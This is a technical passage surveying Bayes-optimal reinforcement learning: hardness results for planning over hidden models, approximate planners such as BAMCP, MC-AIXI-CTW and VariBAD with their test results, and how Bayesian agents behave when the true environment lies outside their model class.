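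The proof is a reduction from a PSPACE-hard problem in which an agent has to identify the state of the world with a limited number of questions. In the corresponding hidden-model MDP, each possible state of the world is a model, the last answer is the visible state, and the actions are the questions and the final guesses. An agent that knew the model would only have to name it, so all the difficulty comes from choosing the questions.

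Chadès and colleagues applied the model to the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four possible actions. Although the population had only two visible states, a standard method took 349 seconds to compute an exact plan five steps ahead, and its value function had 3,753 linear pieces. A method adapted to visible states took 107 seconds and produced 2,052 pieces.

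### How logic problems become planning problems

A small construction shows where the hardness comes from. Take a logical formula made up of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses is the best-known NP-complete problem. We can turn it into planning as follows:

1. Create one MDP for each clause and give all of them the same prior weight.
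2. At step j, the agent sets xⱼ to true or false, and the visible state shows only which variable comes next.
3. In the MDP for a given clause, the agent receives a reward of 1 and stops as soon as a choice makes that clause true. If no choice does, it receives nothing.

Until the agent stops, it sees the same states in every MDP. A deterministic policy therefore defines a single assignment, and its expected total reward is the fraction of clauses the assignment satisfies. The Bayes-optimal policy has value 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

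Each of these MDPs is trivial alone, because the agent only has to set one variable correctly. Together they require an assignment that works for all of them, and 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ possible assignments.

Letting visible coin tosses set every second variable raises the hardness from NP to PSPACE. The agent can then reach value 1 only if there is a first choice such that for every first toss there is a second choice, and so on, with all the clauses satisfied at the end. Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. With 25 tosses, a complete policy has to cover about 34 million sequences.

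Approximating the Bayes-optimal value is also hard. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish a satisfiable formula with three variables per clause from one in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses can be true at once. Therefore, no efficient planner can guarantee a value within 0.12 of the Bayes-optimum in the construction above. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives similar results for several kinds of POMDP.

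Restricting the agent to policies with short descriptions only partly reduces the complexity. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that for finite-horizon POMDPs, computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems where one can guess a solution and check it with the help of a PP calculation.

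These are worst-case results, and some problems are much easier. For bandits with independent arms, the Gittins index can be computed separately for each arm, which avoids planning over all arms jointly. For hidden-model MDPs, *Fast-Tracking Stationary MOMDPs for Adaptive Management Problems* (Péron et al.) shows how to compute a lower bound on the optimal value in polynomial time. The bound is exact when the agent is certain which model is true, since the problem is then an ordinary MDP.

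### Planning for the worst model

Some researchers drop the prior and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over a list of environments. They call such a list a multiple-environment MDP, or a multiple-environment POMDP if the state is hidden. The best policy may have to randomize, as in the earlier example where tossing a fair coin to choose between two arms has a better worst case than any single arm. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that this was already known for multiple-environment MDPs. A Bayes-optimal agent never needs to randomize, although by the earlier geometric argument, the best worst-case policy is also Bayes-optimal for some prior.

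The worst-case problem for finite-horizon multiple-environment POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, like planning in a single POMDP. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and Suilen (2026) showed that it is NP-complete for deterministic POMDPs and for blind MDPs, in which the agent observes nothing. Their proof requires, roughly, that a mixture of environments from a class also belongs to that class. A mixture of blind MDPs is another blind MDP with a larger hidden state, so a list of possible blind MDPs poses no fundamentally new problem, but a mixture of ordinary MDPs is not an MDP. For a range of subclasses that don't meet this condition, the worst-case problem is PSPACE-complete even though planning in a single environment is tractable.

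Complexity results also depend on how the input encodes the horizon. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* assumes a unary encoding, in which a horizon of 1,000 steps adds 1,000 symbols to the input rather than four digits. If the horizon is written in digits, the complexity appears to be unknown even for a single POMDP.

### Learning an unknown list

The agent faces a further difficulty if it also has to learn the models. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon et al., 2021) studies an agent that spends each episode in one of N MDPs, drawn at random. The agent knows neither the MDPs nor which one it is in. The paper proves that the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with N.

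In the hard cases, the agent has to find one particular sequence of actions, like the combination to a lock. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023) gives a lower bound of |A|^(cN) for some positive constant c. Four actions already give about a million sequences of length ten. This exponential growth is consistent with MERL's bound, which is proportional to N, because MERL is given every candidate and stays in one environment, whereas the hidden model in a latent MDP can change with every episode.

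For deterministic latent MDPs, Kwon and colleagues found an algorithm that uses at most on the order of (|S||A|)^N episodes, where N is the number of models. With ten states and four actions, this is 64,000 for three models but about 10¹⁶ for ten. They left open whether a similar bound holds for stochastic models. The problem can be much easier when episodes are long enough for the agent to try every action in every state many times, because it can then tell which episodes belong to the same model.

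A hint about the model before each episode helps only if it is usually informative. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* constructs a case in which a quarter of the hints are uninformative. To prepare for the episodes with uninformative hints, the agent has to experiment during episodes in which it already knows a good action. If N is large enough, its regret over K episodes is at least of order K^(2/3), compared with √K for posterior sampling in a single unknown MDP.

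The table lists the main results. The first five rows concern computability, and the others concern complexity.

| Class | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of computable environments | finite or discounted | ε-optimal policy computable, optimal policy limit computable |
| Countable class that a program can list with its weights | discounted | ε-optimal policy computable, optimal policy limit computable |
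| All computable environments | discounted | no optimal policy computable |
| AIXI's class, value defined by recursion | discounted | ε-optimal policy limit computable, optimal policy in Δ₃ |
| AIXI's class, value defined by the expectimax formula | discounted | ε-optimal policy in Δ₃, optimal policy in Δ₄ |
| One known MDP | finite or discounted | P-complete |
| One known POMDP | finite | PSPACE-complete |
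| Known list of MDPs with a prior | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Known list of blind MDPs or deterministic POMDPs, worst case | finite | NP-complete |
| Known list of POMDPs, worst case | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Unknown list of N MDPs, redrawn every episode | finite episodes | number of episodes exponential in N in the worst case |

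## Approximate Bayes-optimal planning

Exact expectimax is too slow for all but short horizons. An agent can plan faster by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all, or by using a class of environments whose mixture is quick to compute. Its designers can also do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on environments drawn from the prior.

### Tree search over belief states

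Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), which plans in the Bayes-adaptive MDP by simulation. Before each real action, the agent simulates many futures and stores them in a tree whose nodes are possible histories h. For every action a at h, the tree records how many simulations took it, N(h, a), and their average return, Q(h, a). One simulation has four steps:

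1. Draw one MDP from the current posterior.
2. Starting at the root, repeatedly take the action with the highest Q(h, a) + c√(log N(h) / N(h, a)), where N(h) counts the simulations that have reached h, and draw the next state from the sampled MDP. The square root favors actions that few simulations have tried.
3. At the first history that is not yet in the tree, add it, then follow a simple default policy until later rewards are negligible.
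4. Update the counts and averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then observes the real result and updates its posterior.

Drawing the MDP only at the start of a simulation is known as *root sampling*. It gives the same distribution of futures as applying Bayes' rule at every simulated step, which is slow for all but the simplest priors. Suppose an arm has a success rate of 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and 1,000 simulations pull it. About 500 of them use the rate 0.8, and about 400 of these succeed. The other 500 use the rate 0.2, and about 100 succeed. So about 80% of the simulations that continue after a success use the rate 0.8, which matches the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule.

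Guez and colleagues proved by induction that this holds at every node. The proof requires that the choice of action depend only on the statistics in the tree, not on the sampled MDP. If each simulation took the best actions for its own MDP, the agent would plan as if it already knew the environment. In the lever problem, it would then overestimate its value as (1+p)/2.

*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes how root sampling reduces the work needed for K simulations of T steps from about TK posterior samples and many belief updates to about K samples and one update. BAMCP also draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation uses. In a maze with 264 states, this made it 35 times faster.

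As the number of simulations N grows, the estimated value converges in probability to the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error from ending each simulation early. The bias eventually shrinks at a rate of log N / N. But the theorem doesn't give the number of simulations needed for a given accuracy. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying search method has no finite-time regret bound, and that it can take a long time to find the best policy when that policy lies among mostly low rewards. The theorem also requires a suitable c. They give the example of any value above the largest possible return, which would mean c > 20 for γ = 0.95 and rewards up to 1, but they used c = 3 in their experiments.

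### BAMCP's test results

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with three other planners at γ = 0.95, allowing between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds of planning per step. BFS3 also searches a tree of beliefs, but it keeps upper and lower bounds on each value. SBOSS samples several MDPs and combines them optimistically. BEB is Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus. The table gives total undiscounted rewards with confidence intervals:

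| Task | Steps | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 1,000 | 387.6 ± 1.5 | 382.2 ± 1.5 | 371.5 ± 3 | 386 ± 0 |
| 5-by-5 grid | 1,000 | 72.9 ± 3 | 66 ± 5 | 59.3 ± 4 | 67.5 ± 3 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 2,000 | 32.7 ± 3 | 10.4 ± 2 | 21.8 ± 2 | 10 ± 1 |
| Maze with three flags, 264 states | 20,000 | 965.2 ± 73 | 240.9 ± 46 | 671.3 ± 126 | 184.6 ± 35 |

BAMCP's lead over BEB is tiny on the double loop, and on the 5-by-5 grid their confidence intervals overlap. Its lead is substantial on the two larger tasks, even though the other algorithms used their best settings for each task and BAMCP used the same c throughout. In the maze, the agent receives no reward until it has completed a long sequence of moves. BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until its tree reaches that depth, whereas a single successful simulation raises BAMCP's averages. SBOSS performed worse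 with more computation because using more samples made it too optimistic. The closest competitor in the maze was an older method with a published score of 817.6, for which no planning time was available.

These scores show that BAMCP beats other approximations, but they don't measure how close it comes to the optimum. Guez and colleagues tested this separately on a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a Bernoulli arm, where the Gittins index gives the optimal choice. BAMCP converged slowly only when the index was close to 0.5. With counts of 17 successes and 19 failures, for example, the index is 0.5044, and a wrong choice reduces the value by only about 0.04%.

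Root sampling is most useful when beliefs are hard to update. In another test, the agent explored an infinite grid where each row and column had a hidden parameter, and the probability of a reward in a cell was the product of its row and column parameters. One observation therefore gave information about infinitely many other cells, and the agent could only approximate its posterior. Earlier tree searches would have had to repeat this approximation at every node, while BAMCP did it only at the root. BAMCP's reward increased with planning time and was higher with the correct prior than with one that swapped the row and column parameters.

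*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) reports that BAMCP performed close to the state of the art in later comparisons. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the approach to offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It says that BAMCP has solved large problems, but only ones with discrete states and actions.

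### Context-tree weighting

BAMCP avoids updating the mixture during planning. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) instead uses a class of environments for which updates take little computation. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time.

The class consists of *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The number of bits a tree uses can depend on their values. For example, it might use only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two if it is 0. There are 2 trees of depth at most one, 5 of depth at most two and 458,330 of depth at most five. *Context-tree weighting* (CTW), which Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes the exact Bayes mixture over all of them without listing them.

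Each leaf of a tree estimates the probability of a 1 from its own counts. After a zeros and b ones, the estimate is (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). This rule, the KT estimator, is the Bayesian prediction for a coin with a particular prior over its bias. The product of its successive predictions is the probability KT(a, b) of the whole sequence.

Suppose the maximum depth is one, the first bit is 0 and serves only as context, and the next six bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The method keeps three pairs of counts:

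| Node | Zeros | Ones | KT probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, all bits | 3 | 3 | 5/1024 |
| Bits that follow a 0 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 |
| Bits that follow a 1 | 3 | 0 | 5/16 |

The tree without memory gives the sequence a probability of 5/1024. The tree that looks at the previous bit gives it (5/16)(5/16) = 100/1024. Both have prior weight 1/2, so the mixture probability is

(1/2)(5/1024) + (1/2)(100/1024) = 105/2048.

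The posterior weight of the tree with memory is therefore 100/105 = 20/21. The last bit was a 0, so this tree predicts a 1 with probability 7/8, while the other predicts it with probability 1/2. The mixture predicts a 1 with probability (20/21)(7/8) + (1/21)(1/2) = 6/7.

For deeper trees, the same calculation runs at every node n, from the leaves up to the root:

P(n) = (1/2) KT(n) + (1/2) P(n0) P(n1),

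where n0 and n1 are the nodes that look one bit further back. At maximum depth, P(n) is just KT(n). The first term covers the trees that stop at n, and the second covers those that continue. At the root, P is the mixture over every tree in the class, with smaller prior weights for larger trees.

A new bit changes the counts only on the path from the root to one leaf, so updating a tree of maximum depth D involves D + 1 nodes. At D = 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several tasks, this is 97 nodes, although the number of trees in the class has about 10²⁸ digits. The agent keeps a separate context tree for each bit of a percept, so the computation per step is proportional to D times the number of percept bits and doesn't increase as the history gets longer. Actions appear in the contexts, but the agent doesn't predict them.

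MC-AIXI-CTW plans with a tree search much like BAMCP's, but it draws each percept from the mixture itself. It updates the counts during a simulation and reverses the updates afterward.

### MC-AIXI-CTW's results by domain

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems that it had to learn from scratch. In the Tiger problem, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent receives a reward of -100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of -1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent can listen only while sitting, must stand up before it can open a door, and receives 30 for finding the gold.

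The table shows what the agent needed for near-optimal performance. In the last column, a simple planner replaces the tree search. It tries each action, continues with random actions, and picks the action with the best average result.

| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
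| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In most domains, the simple planner did about as well as the full search, so these tests mainly show that the agent can learn a good model. Extended Tiger is the clear exception, because the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or exceeded two earlier general-purpose learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every domain where those two could run. In a version of Pac-Man with limited vision and about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, it learned to avoid walls, find food and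 flee from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

The results provide little evidence about Bayes-optimal exploration, because the agent explored mostly by taking random actions. In tic-tac-toe, the probability of a random action was still about 61% after 500,000 steps. Veness and colleagues then turned exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. They explain that planning far enough ahead for the agent to explore on its own required too much computation. The agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the domain.

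### What suffix trees leave out

The class excludes environments in which events from more than D bits ago still matter, such as a door that stays locked because of an action at step 3. This limit can be tight. In the Pac-Man test, each step takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover less than four steps. The class also excludes environments whose rules change over time.

Other environments are in the class but take far too long to learn. For example, the reward might depend on whether the number of ones in the last 20 bits is odd. A short program can express this rule, so AIXI gives it a high weight, but a suffix tree needs about a million leaves and has to learn each one separately. Veness and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

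For environments that suffix trees of depth D can represent, the expected total squared error in the estimated value of any fixed policy over b steps grows only as log b, so the average error per step goes to zero. But this bound applies to the policy's own history, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent explores enough. Veness and colleagues also use Hutter's theorem to argue that the agent is self-optimizing for ergodic environments of this kind. They acknowledge that the argument isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem requires a countable class and the unknown probabilities at the leaves make this one uncountable. The argument also assumes unlimited simulations and a planning horizon that covers the agent's whole remaining life.

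Kim and Lee still used MC-AIXI-CTW as the approximation of AIXI in their 2026 tests of AIQI. Both agents used context-tree weighting with the same depth and horizon. AIQI did better without any search. One reason may be that small test problems rarely reward deep search, as the near-equal results of the simple planner suggest.

### Training a network on the prior

The third approach moves the computation to a training phase. Designers repeatedly draw an environment from the prior, let a neural network with memory act in it for an episode, and adjust the network's weights to increase its reward. This is called memory-based meta-learning, because the network learns a procedure for learning about each new environment.

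The average reward of a policy π over environments drawn from the prior w is Σ_ν w(ν) V(π, ν), which equals V(π, ξ). Training therefore maximizes the same quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes. The designers only need to sample environments. They don't have to compute a posterior, but the network has to learn how to store information about the environment in its memory.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close trained networks come to the optimum. They used ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They measured closeness in two ways:

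- In the prediction tasks, they added up the relative entropy between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones over an episode.
- In the bandits, several actions can be equally good, so they compared total rewards instead of actions. The benchmark was a player that follows the Gittins index.

Mikulik and colleagues found the two kinds of agent virtually indistinguishable when results were averaged over 500 episodes and ten trained networks per task. The bandit benchmark is not quite exact, though, because the Gittins index is optimal for an infinite horizon, and at γ = 0.95 the first 20 steps carry only 64% of the discount weight.

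They also examined whether the network computes its answers in a similar way to the Bayesian agent. They trained a second network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the original network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the original network stores more information than it needs. For example, the Bayesian agent stores heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same pair of counts, while the network may store them differently. A good match between states alone is weak evidence of similar computation, since even untrained networks often achieved it on the bandit tasks.

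This method is guaranteed to produce a Bayes-optimal policy if the network can represent one and training converges to the best policy. There is no bound on the error after a given amount of training. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. Rare environments are also a weak point, because an environment with prior weight 10⁻⁶ appears in only about one in a million training episodes.

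Perfect training would also reproduce the Bayes-optimal agent's failure to explore. If the lever gives a reward in one of every twenty training environments and γ = 0.9, the network with the highest average reward never pulls it.

### VariBAD

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, gave the network an explicit approximation of the belief state. Their system has three parts:

1. An *encoder* reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the environment. This distribution plays the role of the posterior.
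2. A *decoder* uses these numbers to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including those still to come. Its errors train the encoder, and the agent no longer needs it after training.
3. The *policy* chooses an action from the physical state and the encoder's distribution.

The first test was a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, where Zintgraf and colleagues could program the Bayes-optimal search by hand. Each episode lasted 15 steps, after which the agent returned to the start but kept its memory. They compared each agent's average return with that of a policy that knew where the goal was. The Bayes-optimal agent matched this policy from the second episode, VariBAD from the third, and posterior sampling only in the sixth. Posterior sampling was slow because it walked to one possible goal at a time and often crossed cells it had already ruled out.

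In the other tests, simulated walking robots had to discover their task, such as which direction to run. VariBAD and a simpler recurrent network, RL², were the only methods that adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy that was told the task in advance. Two of the four tasks were relatively undemanding because the robot had only two directions to distinguish. The comparison policy's score is not the Bayes-optimal value, because that policy doesn't have to discover the task. It is not a strict upper limit either, because PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, slightly outscored it, probably due to a different training algorithm. Zintgraf and colleagues note that VariBAD lacks the formal guarantees of some earlier Bayesian methods because it relies on deep networks.

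Later research has changed both the training objective and the kind of agent it produces. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents consider only expected return and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. It modifies meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, and demonstrates them in simple decision experiments.

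*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning to reasoning in large language models. A model that doesn't know which approach will solve a problem can benefit from trying one and switching if it fails, just as the lever agent can benefit from an unrewarded pull. No one can compute the exact Bayes-optimal policy for problems of this size, so a higher score on reasoning tasks shows that the training is useful but doesn't show that the model's behavior is close to Bayes-optimal.

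## When the true environment is outside the class

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the class M contains the true environment μ. Without this assumption, a Bayesian agent can stay wrong forever even about the results of the actions it takes.

### Where the proofs fail

If μ is not in M, then w(μ) = 0, and Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero. The upper bound on the agent's total prediction error, log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, becomes infinite, and Hutter's inequality is undefined because it involves division by zero. The argument for merging of opinions also fails, because it requires ξ to give every event at least w(μ) times its true probability for a positive w(μ).

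The posterior may not converge. Under the mixture ξ, each member's posterior weight is a martingale, so it converges with probability 1. But as Esponda and Pouzo (2026) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, this result applies to histories drawn from the agent's model, while the real history is drawn from μ. The first step of the proof for Thompson sampling relies on the same convergence, so that proof fails here.

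Bayes' rule can become undefined. In the lever problem, ν₁ predicts a reward of 1 and ν₂ a reward of 0. If the lever gives 0.7, both environments assign the percept probability zero, and the update divides by zero. Theories of misspecified learning usually exclude this case by assuming that the class allows every percept that can occur.

### Data the agent doesn't influence

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk described what happens when the percepts are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the agent's actions have no effect on them. For any two members ν and ν′, Bayes' rule gives

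log [w(ν | h)/w(ν′ | h)] = log [w(ν)/w(ν′)] + Σᵢ log [ν(eᵢ)/ν′(eᵢ)].

By the law of large numbers, the average term of the sum approaches D(μ‖ν′) − D(μ‖ν). Here D(μ‖ν) is the relative entropy, the expected value of log μ(e)/ν(e) when the percept e is drawn from μ. If D(μ‖ν) < D(μ‖ν′), the weight of ν′ relative to ν shrinks exponentially. The posterior therefore concentrates on the members of the class with the lowest relative entropy.

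Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent whose candidates for the probability of heads are 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The relative entropies of the fair coin with respect to these candidates are 0.208, 0.126, 0.029 and 0.737 bits per toss. The agent becomes certain of 0.6 because it has the smallest. With equal prior weights, 50 heads in 100 tosses favor 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to 1.

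Suppose this agent can either bet on heads, for a reward of 1 if it wins, or take a sure 0.55. It bets at every step, expecting 0.6 but receiving 0.5 on average. It sees the result of every bet, yet it never stops overestimating its reward. A Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains μ can also settle on the wrong action, but it eventually predicts the value of its own policy correctly.

If two members are equally close to μ, the posterior need not settle. In an example from Berk's paper, the coin is fair, but the only candidates for the probability of heads are 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The logarithm of the odds is a random walk without drift, so whatever its prior, the agent alternates forever between near certainty of 0.75 and near certainty of 0.25. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ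 by about 10, which gives odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favor of one of the two false hypotheses.

### Data that depend on the agent's actions

When actions affect the percepts, the closest member of the class depends on what the agent does. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Each percept also shows two lights, each on with probability 0.9. The agent considers two environments. ν_A has the correct probability for the lights, but its lever gives the reward with probability only 0.2. ν_B has the correct probability for the lever, but each of its lights is on with probability 0.5.

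When the agent pulls the lever, the relative entropy is 1.20 bits for ν_A and 1.06 bits for ν_B. When it plays safe, ν_A predicts perfectly, while the relative entropy for ν_B is still 1.06 bits. An agent that keeps pulling therefore comes to believe ν_B, and one that keeps playing safe comes to believe ν_A. Either belief gives the agent a reason to continue what it was doing. In the long run, the evidence favors ν_B only if the agent pulls on more than 88.5% of the steps.

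With a third light of the same kind, ν_B is off by 1.59 bits at every step, and the posterior shifts to ν_A whatever the agent does. The agent then stops pulling the lever, although ν_B is exactly right about the rewards. This happens because relative entropy counts errors about the lights in the same way as errors about the lever, even though the lights don't matter for reward.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

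The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined the states in which this feedback between actions and beliefs can come to rest. Their definition covers games with many players, but one agent that faces the same decision at every step is enough here. Let σ(a) be the fraction of steps on which the agent takes action a. The distance from μ to a member ν is then the weighted average

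D(σ, ν) = Σₐ σ(a) · D(μ(· | a) ‖ ν(· | a)).

The frequencies σ are a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief b over M such that

- every action with positive frequency maximizes the expected immediate reward under b, and
- b gives weight only to members that minimize D(σ, ν).

The definition of a Nash equilibrium keeps the first condition but replaces the second with a requirement that beliefs be correct. In the example with two lights, always pulling and always playing safe are both Berk-Nash equilibria. The original lever agent that never pulls is also in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, even though its class contains μ, because both environments in the class perfectly predict the outcome of the safe action and the agent cannot tell them apart from its data.

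Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 and 20 respectively. The seller believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true averages fit a = 42 and b = 4, which the seller considers impossible.

| Seller's prices | Best-fitting (a, b) | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 | Preferred price |
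|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | (40, 3) | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always 10 | from (33, 3.1) to (37, 3.5) | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 in 35 of 36 periods | (40, 10/3) | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |

If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales at that price exactly but greatly overestimates sales at 10, so the seller wants to raise the price. The data from the high price then make the low price look better. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the last row, in which the seller charges the wrong price once every 36 periods and gives up 2% of the attainable revenue. The seller predicts average revenue correctly because the line's overestimate of sales at the high price (about 6.7 instead of 2) offsets its underestimate at the low price (about 33.3 instead of 34). Sales at each price contradict the line, but no line that the seller considers possible fits the data better overall,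 so the seller keeps this one.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite problem of this kind has at least one equilibrium, provided that the class allows for all possible percepts. As with the seller, the equilibrium may require a mixture of actions.

### Actions and beliefs that never settle

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had already studied a special case of the seller's problem, in which each of two prices produces data that make the other look better. This case has no equilibrium with a single price, so the seller never settles on one.

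*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) gives a simpler example of the same effect. At each step, the agent bets on whether a number will be 0 or 1. If it bets on 0, the number is 1 with probability 3/4, and if it bets on 1, the number is 1 with probability 1/4. The agent thinks its bet has no influence on the number. Each bet makes the other one look better, so it switches back and forth forever, but the share of each bet converges to 1/2. The agent then expects to win half of its bets, although it wins only a quarter. It would reject a sure reward of 0.4 at every step, because it always estimates that one of the two bets wins at least half of the time.

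Esponda and colleagues prove such results by tracking the frequencies of past actions. They showed that the posterior eventually concentrates on members that nearly minimize D(σ, ν) for the frequencies so far, whether or not those frequencies converge. The next action depends on the posterior, and after t steps one more action changes the frequencies by at most about 1/t. The frequencies therefore approximately follow a differential equation in which they always move toward the currently preferred action.

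These frequencies can also cycle forever, and the beliefs cycle with them. In a variant of another example by Esponda and colleagues, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always matches the agent's move in the same round. The agent thinks that the opponent chooses at random with fixed, unknown probabilities, and it starts with a count of 1 for each move. A win gives 0.6, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

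The agent begins with rock. The opponent also plays rock, so the agent switches to paper and plays it 7 times, until paper is common enough to make scissors attractive. It then plays scissors 38 times, rock 193 times and paper 968 times. Each run is about five times as long as the one before, because the agent needs more and more new data to outweigh the old. Its estimated probability that the opponent will play rock swings between about 3% and 81% forever. The agent loses no reward from this cycle, since every game against this opponent is a draw.

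Esponda and colleagues proved that beliefs converge, rather than cycle like this, when a single number describes the class, provided that each set of frequencies has a unique best-fitting member and regularity conditions hold. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved convergence for continuous actions when one number summarizes the agent's beliefs.

### Where actions can settle

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, proved that if the agent settles on one action, that action must be a *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium, meaning it is optimal under every belief over the members of the class closest to the true environment. In an ordinary Berk-Nash equilibrium, the action only has to be optimal under one such belief.

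For the fair coin with candidates 0.25 and 0.75, always betting on heads is a Berk-Nash equilibrium because a belief in 0.75 supports it. But the agent's belief keeps swinging to 0.25, and the agent then prefers tails. Always betting on heads is therefore not a uniform equilibrium, and the agent cannot settle on it.

The result holds for every discount factor, even though the equilibrium condition involves only the next reward. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that a patient agent doesn't settle on an action until it sees no more value in experimenting. From then on, it acts as if only the next reward mattered.

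In the other direction, they studied *uniformly strict* equilibria, in which the action is the only optimal one under all of those beliefs. For each such equilibrium, there are initial beliefs from which the agent settles on it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Both equilibria in the example with two lights are uniformly strict, so an agent's prior can determine whether it ends up with 0.8 or 0.5 per step. If the agent thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes, it has a positive probability of settling on any given uniformly strict equilibrium, whatever its initial belief. The same holds for a sufficiently patient agent that treats the actions as independent arms of a bandit.

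These theorems assume that the agent faces the same decision at every step. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to problems with a physical state. No comparable description of long-run behavior exists for environments whose percepts depend on the entire history.

### A wrong prior on the right class

An agent may also have the right class but the wrong weights. Suppose the environment is drawn from a prior w, but the agent uses w′. Let ε be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of environments. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the average value of any policy differs by at most ε between the two priors. The Bayes-optimal policy for w′ therefore loses at most 2ε on average under w compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for w, or 2εH in total reward over H undiscounted steps.

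In 2021, Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved a related bound for Thompson sampling in bandits. Apart from logarithmic factors, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most on the order of εH² less expected total reward than it would with the right prior. They also showed that this bound is tight up to constant factors in the worst case. The extra factor of H appears because the agent samples again at every step. Each draw leads to a different action with probability up to about 2ε, and each different action can affect all later rewards. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the earlier bound is 0.2 and this one is about 10.

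Both bounds apply to the average over environments drawn from w. In a single environment, a tiny error in the prior can greatly reduce the agent's reward, as it did for the lever agent that never pulled because its p was 0.09 instead of 0.10.

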